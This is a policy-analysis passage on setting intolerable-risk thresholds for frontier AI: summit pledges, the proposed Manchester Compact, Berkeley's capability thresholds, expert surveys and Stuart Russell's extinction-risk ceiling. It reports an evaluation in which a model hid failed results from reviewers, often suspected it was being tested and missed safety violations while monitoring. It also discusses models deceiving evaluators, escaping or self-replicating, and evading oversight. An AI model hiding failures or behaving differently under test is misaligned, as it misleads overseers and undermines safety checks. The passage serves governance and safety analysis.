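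The participants also warned that a probability can hide value judgements. "How safe is safe enough?" is a question about what people are willing to risk and for whose benefit, but a limit such as 1 in 10,000 can look like a scientific result. This is a stronger reason to involve more people in setting the limit than to avoid using numbers. Phrases such as "meaningfully assist" also contain value judgements, and a probability at least makes it easier for people to see how much risk someone has decided they should bear.

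Thresholds are useful only if someone can check them, and participants saw an advantage in capability thresholds because governments and other outsiders can assess them as well as developers can. Several said it was difficult to translate between a limit on risk and a limit on capability, and noted that uncertainty about risk modelling had led organisations to set thresholds in quite different ways. If two states agreed on a probability but translated it into different capability limits, one could permit a model that the other had to stop.

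Developers had meanwhile converged on similar dangers, mainly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems acting autonomously. Participants called this an emerging consensus but warned against groupthink and against holding every danger to the same standard when the evidence varies so much. Cybercrime, for instance, has a long record, while harm from autonomous systems is mostly new. Participants did not settle what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. States that promised to identify thresholds would still have to agree on a response for the thresholds to have any effect.

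The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, did not revive the promise either. India chose the impact of AI as the theme and emphasized spreading its benefits. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration. On safety, they relied mainly on voluntary industry measures and shared technical resources, and set no thresholds. Several leading developers made new voluntary commitments to share aggregate findings on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. These commitments might help people who use AI in languages developers had neglected, but they do not address how much catastrophic risk a developer may create.

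France and India, which hosted the two summits after Seoul, had both signed the Ministerial Statement. Neither summit's declaration withdrew the undertaking on thresholds, and no government had to explain what had happened to it. The Paris Declaration of November 2026, a separate text from a smaller group of states and companies, did not set a level of risk either.

### Burnham's proposal for a Manchester Compact

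In September 2026, on the eve of the UN General Assembly, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told reporters that Britain would try to broker a worldwide agreement on AI when it chaired the G20. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker", citing its relations with the EU, the United States and China and the expertise of the AI Security Institute. Burnham promised a middle course between AI's benefits and its dangers.

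The proposal became more urgent on 30 November, when Burnham gave evidence to a committee of MPs. The day before, the AI Security Institute's directors had sent him a four-page briefing on the risks, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They were particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human involvement. They thought this had come "a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

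The directors' evidence included figures from the companies themselves. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued the work its research agents did in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding equity. The directors also wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

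The institute's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that compliance with any limit could be hard to check. By Faisal's account, the model hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85% of runs it suspected it was being tested. When it reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could see the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use. A state could then wrongly conclude that a model was under an agreed threshold, even if its testers were competent and the developer had cooperated.

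The directors' main conclusion was that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They held this view but remained "highly uncertain", and they gave no probability. This was a reasonable way to brief a prime minister. But if states had agreed to keep the yearly risk of losing control below, say, 1 in 10,000, Burnham could not have determined from this briefing whether the risk exceeded that limit.

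Burnham called on other nations to accept the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and proposed four guardrails for what the government calls the Manchester Compact, after the city that will host the G20 summit. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets them out:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
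- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

These guardrails don't specify a probability, a capability that would trigger action or a severity of harm to prevent. The word "always" in the underlying principle allows no loss of control. But if developers have no method for making a model consistently do what they intend, nobody can guarantee that humans will always keep control of today's models, let alone later ones. Governments would then have to either follow the principle literally and stop frontier development until such a method existed, or let development continue and accept some chance of losing control without saying how large.

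The first guardrail does not specify how much risk is tolerable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company's AI agents attempt 200 seriously dangerous actions a year, its staff and monitoring software stop 99 out of 100, and one in 1,000 of the missed actions leads to a catastrophe. The yearly risk of catastrophe is then 200 × 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 500. The company could still fairly claim that people can nearly always tell when its AI goes wrong and step in. For the Compact to limit this risk, states would have to decide whether 1 in 500 is tolerable, or at least how many dangerous actions the staff and software may miss.

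The guardrails on transparency and independent checking would do more to support a limit. A duty to report incidents could provide some of the missing data, as it does in aviation. Independent experts could check whether a company had estimated its risks honestly and whether its safeguards worked. But without an agreed level, they would have to judge the remaining risk against the company's own threshold or their own opinion.

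The guardrails cover the danger from models used only inside a company better than the Seoul statement did. In 2024, the ministers referred to "commercially or publicly available" models when they wrote about setting up frameworks for managing AI risks. A company that uses a model only in its own laboratory, to help build the next one, could fall outside such a framework. Burnham's warning is largely about AI of this kind. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

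### Standards and the G20 timetable

The AI Security Institute is supposed to provide the details. It will publish proposals for new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, after which Britain takes over the G20 presidency. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, describes agreement on technical standards as Britain's first task. Burnham hopes leaders will agree the Compact at their summit in November 2027.

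A standard could contain a numeric limit, but the AI Security Institute's earlier plans suggest something milder. In October it proposed to work with developers on technical practices that could later inform formal standards, and said it was not seeking to mandate requirements. Such standards might specify how to test a model or monitor its agents. They would probably help developers manage risk better, and states could compare their tests more easily. But like existing process standards, they would not set a limit on the risk that remains.

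Britain has not settled the matter at home either. Breese (2026) found in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling in October to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Burnham has since set up a Cabinet committee on AI, but wants common international principles before any British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids a law that the Compact might soon contradict. It also leaves Britain with no AI risk limit of its own to offer as a starting point, although its nuclear regulator has used risk limits for decades.

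November 2027 is also a long way off for this technology. The summit is almost a year away, and the share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Burnham told MPs that the world couldn't wait until then, so some safeguards may have to come first. Barker (2026) notes in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that, judging by the prime minister's first four months in office, his timeline could shift dramatically. The ministers at Seoul gave themselves less than nine months and missed their deadline, but they had no presidency to keep the subject on the agenda and no institute assigned to draft a text.

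Enikos reports the precedent of Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who brought governments together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. That effort eventually produced a shared numerical standard. At Brown's London summit in April 2009, leaders agreed in general terms that banks should hold more and better capital to absorb losses. In September 2010 the Basel Committee, where central banks and bank regulators write common standards, raised the minimum for the safest kind of capital from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. G20 leaders endorsed the new rules that November, and countries then wrote them into their own law.

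Burnham could follow the same order, with leaders agreeing a principle first and a technical body setting a number later. But the bankers had several advantages. Accountants could measure capital, the Basel Committee had existed since the 1970s and had set a minimum before, and governments had just spent enormous sums rescuing banks. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore. Days before Burnham gave evidence to MPs, a cyberattack, probably carried out with help from AI, forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. The attack has made AI a more pressing subject in Britain, but it was a much smaller shock than the collapse of the banking system. If states agree a limit only after a disaster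 on that scale, the limit will come too late to prevent that disaster.

By contrast, all G20 members backed US-led AI principles under the American presidency in 2026 that favour innovation and existing regulators over new ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. The principles also favour rules aimed at demonstrated harms rather than hypothetical ones. A government could use this preference to support limits on AI-assisted cyberattacks, which already happen. It would be much harder to reconcile with a limit on the risk that humans lose control of AI, since a limit might be useless once that harm had been demonstrated.

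Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can use its presidency to lead on preventing a loss of control, but needs the United States and China on board. Most of the leading developers are in those two countries, so a compact without them would leave out most of the risk. Neither is certain to join. Stan (2026) reports in *'Rise to this moment'* that President Donald Trump rejects the kind of global AI rules Burnham wants. China did not sign at Seoul, the only summit where states pledged to work on thresholds.

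The United States and China both signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, so a text acceptable to both is possible, but neither declaration required them to limit their developers. The four guardrails are general enough that both might sign them too, especially if each government could decide for itself what counts as human control. Negotiation would be harder if Britain asked them to specify a capability or level of risk at which development must stop.

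## Recommended thresholds for intolerable risk from researchers and civil society

Governments presented no joint thresholds at Paris, but several groups outside government had drafted recommendations for them. The most detailed are in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers propose, for example, how much help with planning a biological attack is too much, but not what yearly chance of a catastrophe is too high.

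### What counts as intolerable

Raman and colleagues define intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety and human rights, of inequality or economic loss, or of "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The harm might come from deliberate misuse, a malfunction or a chain of smaller failures. They cover eight categories:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
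- cyberattacks
- models acting without human oversight
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception
- toxic content, including sexual images of children
- discrimination
- socioeconomic disruption, such as mass unemployment

An earlier draft from November 2024 covered only malicious uses of dangerous capabilities. After discussions at their workshops and new policy drafts, the researchers became convinced that harm was most likely to build up gradually, as AI systems took over decisions in areas such as lending and health care.

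The wider definition makes international agreement harder. Nearly every government would regard an engineered pandemic as severe harm, but governments disagree about which changes in values are unwelcome. One might object to the spread of religious scepticism and another to the loss of a free press. The researchers accept that countries differ in their tolerance even for the risk of physical damage, since a rich country may be able to afford repairs that would ruin a poor one. States that wanted a common limit would probably have to start with the weapons category and leave much of the rest to national law.

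### Baseline, margin and uncertainty

For weapons, Raman and colleagues rely mainly on human uplift studies. Researchers ask two groups to plan an attack, one using only the internet and the other also using the AI model. Experts then score the plans on qualities such as accuracy and completeness. The model's uplift is the difference between the groups' scores.

The usual baseline is what people can find on the web. For skilled attackers, the researchers suggest also comparing the model with specialist textbooks and documents that aren't online. They warn against using only other AI models as the baseline, because the total risk could then gradually increase. Suppose novices score 20 out of 100 with the internet alone, and each new model lets them score 10 points more than the last. After four models they score 60, yet no developer has reported an increase of more than 10. Measured against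 the internet baseline, the uplift would already be 30 points with the third model. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw them after a mistake.

The researchers set the limit at a "substantial" uplift, because a limit at any uplift a study can detect would punish developers for building sensitive tests. The limit is still below a "severe" uplift, which would bring a non-expert up to the level of a human expert, and the gap leaves a safety margin for poor estimates and failed safeguards. Some thresholds should also be set without counting on safeguards, because at the time users could bypass nearly all of them or remove them by training the model further.

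Small studies give imprecise results, so the researchers suggest that a developer could check whether the upper end of the confidence interval, and not just the average, is below the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 points and a study finds an average uplift of 20, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 32. The true uplift could plausibly be over the limit, so the developer should run a larger study. With nine times as many participants, the interval would be about a third as wide. If the average stayed at 20, the interval would run from 16 to 24 and the model would pass. Under this rule, uncertainty counts against the developer, whereas a rule that used only the average could let a developer pass by chance with a small study.

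### The weapons threshold in practice

Raman and colleagues consider a model an intolerable risk if it is substantially more useful than baseline sources for planning or carrying out an attack with weapons of mass destruction. They offer three ways to put a number on "substantial", depending on how the assessors rate the model's effect. The model is over the limit if, at any stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

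- raises the attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points
- raises the accuracy, completeness or a similar quality of the plan by at least 25 points out of 100
- takes a non-expert at least halfway to the level of a human expert, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 points

These rules can give different answers about the same model. If novices score 30 without the model and 50 with it, the gain is 20 points, which is under the limit for accuracy. But if experts score 70, the novices have moved exactly halfway to expert level, which puts the model over the limit. Two states could therefore adopt the Berkeley recommendations, rate the model in different ways and reach opposite conclusions.

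Applying the limit to each stage separately can also miss a large increase in an attacker's overall chance of success. When Meta tested its Llama 3 model, experts scored attack plans across four stages. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of four stages, and so about a 6% chance of completing them all. A model that adds 20 percentage points at every stage stays below the limit of 25, but it raises the overall chance to about 24% (0.7⁴), almost four times as high.

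Even a perfectly measured uplift doesn't show how likely an attack is. In the earlier invented case, five groups a year try to build a weapon and one in ten finished weapons is released. The model just described would add 5 × 1/10 × 0.18, or about 1 in 11, to the yearly chance of an attack, nearly 900 times the 1 in 10,000 that the limit allowed. Real groups would probably succeed much less often than this calculation assumes, because writing a good plan in an exercise is easier than building a weapon. The Berkeley figure of 25 points is therefore a capability threshold, and states would need much more information to connect it to a tolerable level of risk.

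The researchers chose uplift studies partly because direct estimates of such rare events have been unreliable. They cite an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that accidental releases from laboratories studying dangerous pathogens could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. The range is wide, and other experts strongly disputed the assumptions behind it.

The researchers also want evaluators to test models in combination, because testing a model alone can miss what it could do with other tools. In one experiment, scientists made simple changes to an AI model for finding new medicines, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 toxic molecules, including some that it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. A chatbot that could operate such a tool might be much more dangerous than its answers alone suggested.

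### Cyber operations, autonomy and deception

Most of the other thresholds are qualitative. For cyber operations, a model would cross the limit if it had the expertise and ingenuity to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, if it changed attackers' methods faster than defenders could adapt, or if it exposed new kinds of targets. For autonomy, a model would cross the limit if it could copy itself or escape to other computers, carry out open-ended research that contributed to critical steps in improving AI models, or substantially speed up AI research. Raman and colleagues also include help with developing lethal autonomous weapons, which several governments are openly building.

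The researchers say that a threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators, given the same resources, to reach the same verdict. Several of their own thresholds are not that specific. One concerns models that substantially speed up AI research, but it doesn't specify how much faster the research would have to go. By August 2026, AI led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, which is a good reason to think its models had substantially sped up AI research. Anthropic could reply that leading part of the work is not the same as speeding it up. Crossing the threshold would not necessarily require a halt, since the researchers intend some thresholds only to trigger stronger precautions.

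The researchers insist that a model must not be able to deceive its evaluators substantially and persistently about its abilities or safety. Deception could make every other threshold ineffective, because a model might hide its knowledge of biological weapons, pass its tests and then help a terrorist. Evaluators can look for inconsistent answers, read the model's written reasoning or search its internal activity for signs that it represents its own statement as false. They judged none of these methods reliable enough when the stakes are high.

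They therefore suggest measuring how well a model can tell a test from real use, an ability that a deceptive model would need. Random guessing is right 50% of the time, and they provisionally set the limit at 60%. Unless there is strong evidence that the model's aims match its developer's, the developer should stop scaling up the model at that point, because the results of many other tests may be untrustworthy.

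In the AI Security Institute's 2026 evaluation, GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test in 85% of runs. This alone doesn't put it over the 60% limit, because a model that always suspected a test would be right only half the time, given equal numbers of tests and real uses. Astra would exceed the limit only if it suspected a test in fewer than 65% of real uses, so applying the limit would require data on real uses as well as tests. Raman and colleagues acknowledge the harder problem that a model could recognise tests perfectly and deliberately answer at random when evaluators ask. It would then score 50%, so a low score is weak evidence of safety for the most capable models.

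### Setting limits without good data

Raman and colleagues call for "good, not perfect" thresholds because they want to prevent severe harms before any occur, and data on such harms are scarce. When in doubt, they would set the limit low. For instance, they accept that novices' access to knowledge about weapons might be tolerable if novices had almost no chance of obtaining the materials. Since nobody can estimate that chance reliably, the researchers base the limit on access to the knowledge alone.

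This caution would hold back some models that would never have contributed to an attack. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding mass deaths, provided governments can revise the thresholds as they learn more. The experts who set aviation's collision target also had to choose within a wide range, though they had accident records to work from.

The researchers also hold that no benefit excuses failing to make every reasonable effort to avoid an intolerable risk. Regulators would weigh benefits against risks only below the intolerable level. A developer therefore could not justify a small chance of a pandemic with the promise of new medicines. This protection is especially important when many of the people at risk had no say in the decision. The absolute limit is stricter than British nuclear practice, which allows exceptions for old waste stores.

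An absolute rule fits weapons better than some of the other categories. Models that find flaws in software help defenders as well as attackers, and the researchers would draw a firm line earlier for weapons of mass destruction than for cyberattacks, because software is quicker to patch than physical defences are to build. Their threshold for unemployment applies to systems that could displace a substantial number of jobs without measures such as a basic income, so compensation can make the same job losses tolerable. Even an absolute rule needs a probability threshold, because almost any very capable model has some chance of contributing to a catastrophe.

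### Requests to governments before and after Paris

Behrens and Özcan, who compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, also wrote recommendations for the Paris summit for their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). CFG's *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* recommended that governments agree that the world needs standard thresholds for advanced AI, adopt interim thresholds and keep updating them, settle on common definitions of terms such as "frontier AI" and "deception", and commit to creating national AI regulators by the end of 2025.

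The interim thresholds would be qualitative. They would cover a model's ability to help synthesise biological agents, to replicate itself, and to alter and improve its own code, and would include an upper limit on training compute. Experts would quantify the thresholds where possible. CFG argued that imperfect thresholds would protect the public better than none, and cited radiology and food safety, where experts had set interim limits by consensus when data were scarce.

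This order of work is more realistic than asking governments for a probability straight away, and ministers at Seoul had already named two of the same dangers. But some of the descriptions would have dated quickly. Models that lead a quarter of a company's AI research can presumably help improve their own code, so governments would by now have to decide how much improvement is too much. CFG wanted the summits to revise the thresholds regularly, but later hosts did not keep the subject on the agenda.

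CFG also proposed that a model declared low-risk in one country with adequate AI laws could enter other markets without a new review. This would resemble the mutual recognition of approvals in aviation, and would give developers a reason to want common thresholds.

The summit's official consultation involved many more people but produced less detail. *Citizens and Experts Unite*, published by The Future Society, the AI governance nonprofit that led the expert part, describes contributions from more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts. Participants strongly supported a report card on companies' commitments and "clear thresholds for oversight". The French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) later listed AI risk thresholds among the main concerns identified by the consultation. According to Raman and colleagues, the consultation report also called on the network of AI safety institutes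 to produce a concrete plan that developers and evaluators could follow. This is evidence of public demand for thresholds, but a threshold for oversight only determines when a regulator starts to examine a model. People who agree that regulators should examine powerful models may still disagree widely about how much risk those models should be allowed to pose.

The discussion has continued since Paris. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a closed-door session at which 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from frontier AI companies and government safety institutes, worked on identifying unacceptable risks. According to The Future Society's *2025 Athens Roundtable Report*, participants at the same event explored internationally enforceable thresholds. The report identifies a constructive role for middle powers and significant value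 in strengthening existing international forums rather than relying mainly on new institutions. By then The Future Society had helped launch a campaign for red lines, which are prohibitions that do not specify a probability.

### What surveyed experts agreed on

The broadest evidence of expert opinion comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025), a study by researchers at the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In September and October 2024, they invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and only about 115 people were still answering by the end.

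Respondents rejected the idea that companies should set thresholds alone, and were also mildly against leaving the job to governments:

| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

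The experts wanted thresholds to be internationally harmonised (1.14) and, most of all, verifiable by outsiders (1.56). Diplomats could harmonise thresholds by negotiating an agreement among themselves, but many of these experts would probably want a wider panel to propose the level first.

Respondents agreed that there should be a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), with separate thresholds for different kinds of harm (1.22). But they were neutral on whether developers should be strictly forbidden to deploy a system that exceeds a risk threshold (0.00), mainly because they did not trust current methods of estimating risk. One participant in a parallel public consultation wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Respondents only moderately supported basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), other industries' limits (0.61) or cost-benefit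 analysis (0.59). The support for cost-benefit analysis suggests that many experts would not treat every limit on intolerable risk as absolute.

Respondents were most divided over defining some thresholds by training compute, followed by using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development. Respondents from companies tended to disagree with using compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while others tended to agree (0.79). Company respondents were also slightly against deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), while others were in favour (0.70). This second disagreement matters for any agreement between states, because a tolerable level of risk would affect developers mainly through the capability limits derived from it.

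The sample limits what these results can show. About a fifth of respondents who gave their sector worked in the private sector, and 61% of those who gave their location lived in the United States, Britain or France. Schuett and colleagues note that the survey did not include a direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea, and may have implied that they are. The scores are better evidence of how experts would design thresholds than of how many experts want them.

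*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 safety measures. One measure was a limit on risk or capabilities, set by a third party such as a regulator, that would trigger an immediate halt to development or deployment. Across four dangers, between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that this would effectively reduce risk, and only 3% called it technically infeasible. Agreement was higher for reporting incidents and sharing security information, at 70% to 91%.

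Raman and colleagues cite the lower set of figures as evidence of agreement that third parties need to set thresholds. This overstates the findings, because Uuk and colleagues caution that experts who think a measure would work do not necessarily want governments to adopt it. They also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it, but no such regulator exists internationally.

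### The missing probabilities

Raman and colleagues show where probabilities would go in their thresholds but deliberately leave the figures blank. In one example, a model reaches the threshold if it speeds up AI development by y% and thereby makes a loss of control z% more likely. They think governments should decide how much harm society will accept, and developers should then prove that their models stay within that limit.

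Governments could begin with the researchers' recommended severity scales, which sort harms into bands such as up to 10 deaths, 11 to 100 deaths, and so on into the millions. They would then set a maximum yearly probability for each band, much as Farmer did in 1967 for releases from nuclear reactors. Choosing these probabilities is a political decision that governments could make without waiting for better science.

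The link between y and z is a scientific problem. A developer can estimate y by comparing how long research projects take with and without the model, but nobody has a record of past losses of control from which to estimate how much z rises as a result. If states agreed to cap z at 0.1%, one laboratory might conclude that doubling research speed was within the limit and another that a 10% increase exceeded it.

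## Stuart Russell's proposed ceiling on extinction risk

Raman and colleagues left the probabilities for governments to fill in. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a figure for the worst case, human extinction from AI. He thinks people could accept a chance of at most 1 in 100 million a year, and perhaps only 1 in a billion. If AI company leaders are even roughly right about the danger, the actual risk is hundreds of thousands of times higher.

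### Where the number comes from

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Russell told the journalist Whitworth in December 2025 that if a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown is acceptable, the limit for extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reported his pre-trial testimony that month for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar events, and that people would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". The jury did not hear this argument because the judge barred him from discussing extinction at the trial, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

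The nuclear comparison is fairly weak. A limit of 1 in 10 million is 100 times stricter than even France's limit on reactor core damage, and the record is much worse than either limit allows, with five well-known meltdowns in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000. Russell's meltdown figure also varies. Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that Russell used 1 in a million in a Munich talk but kept the ceiling on extinction risk at 1 in 100 million.

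The ceiling is also lenient in terms of expected deaths. If a meltdown eventually killed 10,000 people, extinction would kill 800,000 times as many, but Russell's limit for extinction is only 10 to 100 times lower. For extinction to carry the same expected deaths as a reactor with a 1 in 10 million annual chance of a meltdown, the ceiling would have to be about 1 in 8 trillion a year.

The asteroid comparison is more accurate. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million per century, or 1 in 100 million a year. At Russell's looser ceiling, AI would add about as much risk as asteroids already do.

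American nuclear regulators also chose a limit by comparison with existing risks. Since 1986, their safety goal has been that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, cites this limit as a precedent for AI. Ord estimates the total natural extinction risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 1 in a million per year. 0.1% of that is 1 in a billion per year, which is Russell's stricter figure. The exact match is luck, since Ord's estimates are rough, but it suggests that Russell's range is not extreme by the standards of nuclear regulation.

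With 8 billion people alive, an extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year comes to 80 expected deaths a year, and 1 in a billion comes to 8. Road accidents, by comparison, kill more than a million people a year. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) uses the same arithmetic to show that small reductions are worthwhile, because lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation.

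Russell wants developers to prove that a system's risk is under the limit before they deploy it. *Taking control* and *Affirmative safety* (2024) also put the burden of proof on developers. Under such a rule, a developer that could not estimate the risk would have to wait, whereas today it can usually deploy anyway.

In New Delhi in February 2026, Russell asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* reported that he also said governments were letting companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He did not repeat his proposed ceiling on extinction risk in either interview.

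### What AI company leaders have estimated

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the best-known estimate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him putting the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. His estimate included harm from people, organizations and states as well as from the models themselves. In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Musk, who founded xAI, has said around 20%, according to Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but he did not attach a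 percentage to this remark.

Whitworth also attributes a 10% estimate to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, apparently by mistake. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai calls the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but expects humanity to rise to the challenge. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) attributes the 10% to Fridman, the interviewer.

These figures are hard to compare with Russell's ceiling. Scribner notes that people who estimate "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, sometimes mean extinction and sometimes the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. Amodei's wording would cover disasters that most people survived. The leaders also gave no time period for their figures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an extinction probability can be informative when its time horizon and endpoint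 are clear, but that otherwise its apparent precision can hide large differences between assessments.

Two researchers have given more specific estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put it at one in three over ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*. If the risk is the same every year, these estimates come to at least 1% and about 4% a year.

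Estimates from the wider field are lower but still far above the ceiling. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. If all of that 5% were extinction risk spread evenly over a century, the annual risk would be about 50,000 times Russell's looser limit.

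These estimates are all opinions. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. But the estimates would have to be too high by a very large factor for the risk to be under the ceiling.

### How the period changes the comparison

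Comparing a total probability with a yearly limit requires assuming a time period. If the yearly risk is constant and the total over T years is p, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T). For a 25% chance of extinction over 25 years, this is 1 − 0.75^(1/25), or about 1.1% a year, roughly a million times the looser ceiling of 1 in 100 million. The table shows how many times the yearly risk would exceed that ceiling under other assumptions. Against the stricter ceiling of 1 in a billion, every entry would be ten times larger.

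| Period | 10% chance of extinction in total | 25% chance of extinction in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 million | 2.8 million |
| 25 years | 420,000 | 1.1 million |
| 50 years | 210,000 | 570,000 |
| 100 years | 110,000 | 290,000 |

Russell told Whitworth that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". A 10% risk over a century would give this range, since it is about 0.1% a year, which is 100,000 times the looser ceiling and a million times the stricter one. In Munich he put the gap at a factor of 10 million. That figure comes from dividing a total risk of 1 in 10 by a yearly limit of 1 in 100 million, so it is correct only if the whole risk falls within one year.

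Much of the danger could come when a company first builds a system it can't control. A developer could then stay under a yearly ceiling for decades and far exceed it in a single month. States would probably need a limit for each major training run or deployment as well as one for each year.

### Dividing a world ceiling among developers

Russell's number makes sense only as a limit for the whole world, because humanity can go extinct only once and it doesn't matter whose system causes it. If 20 developers equally shared a ceiling of 1 in 100 million a year, each could create an annual risk of 1 in 2 billion.

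Dividing the risk allowance equally would let a small company create as much risk as the largest one, while dividing it in proportion to computing power would favour companies that are already ahead. States could also let developers trade their shares, as some governments do with carbon emission permits, but a company would first have to show how much of its share was unused before selling it.

States would also need to hold back part of the allowance for secret projects and stolen models. Open-weight models would use up some of it every year, because people keep running them after the developer has moved on to newer ones. Some dangers might arise only when several companies' systems interact, so they wouldn't belong to any one developer's share. Each of these factors would lower the limit for an individual developer below 1 in 2 billion, which is already far too small to check from accident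 records.

### The Compton constant and other limits

The physicist Arthur Compton may have set a ceiling on extinction risk during the Second World War, when he led one of the laboratories on the American atomic bomb project. Scientists on the project considered whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Compton discussed the problem with the writer Pearl Buck in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account, according to which he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower.

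The figure is unreliable. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but simply impossible. A 1946 report by three of the project's scientists had shown that a burning section of air would always lose energy faster than the reactions produced it. Physicists could settle the question with known physics, but nobody can do a comparable calculation for an AI system more capable than any that exists. If Buck's version is true, a few people also secretly set the limit for everyone on Earth.

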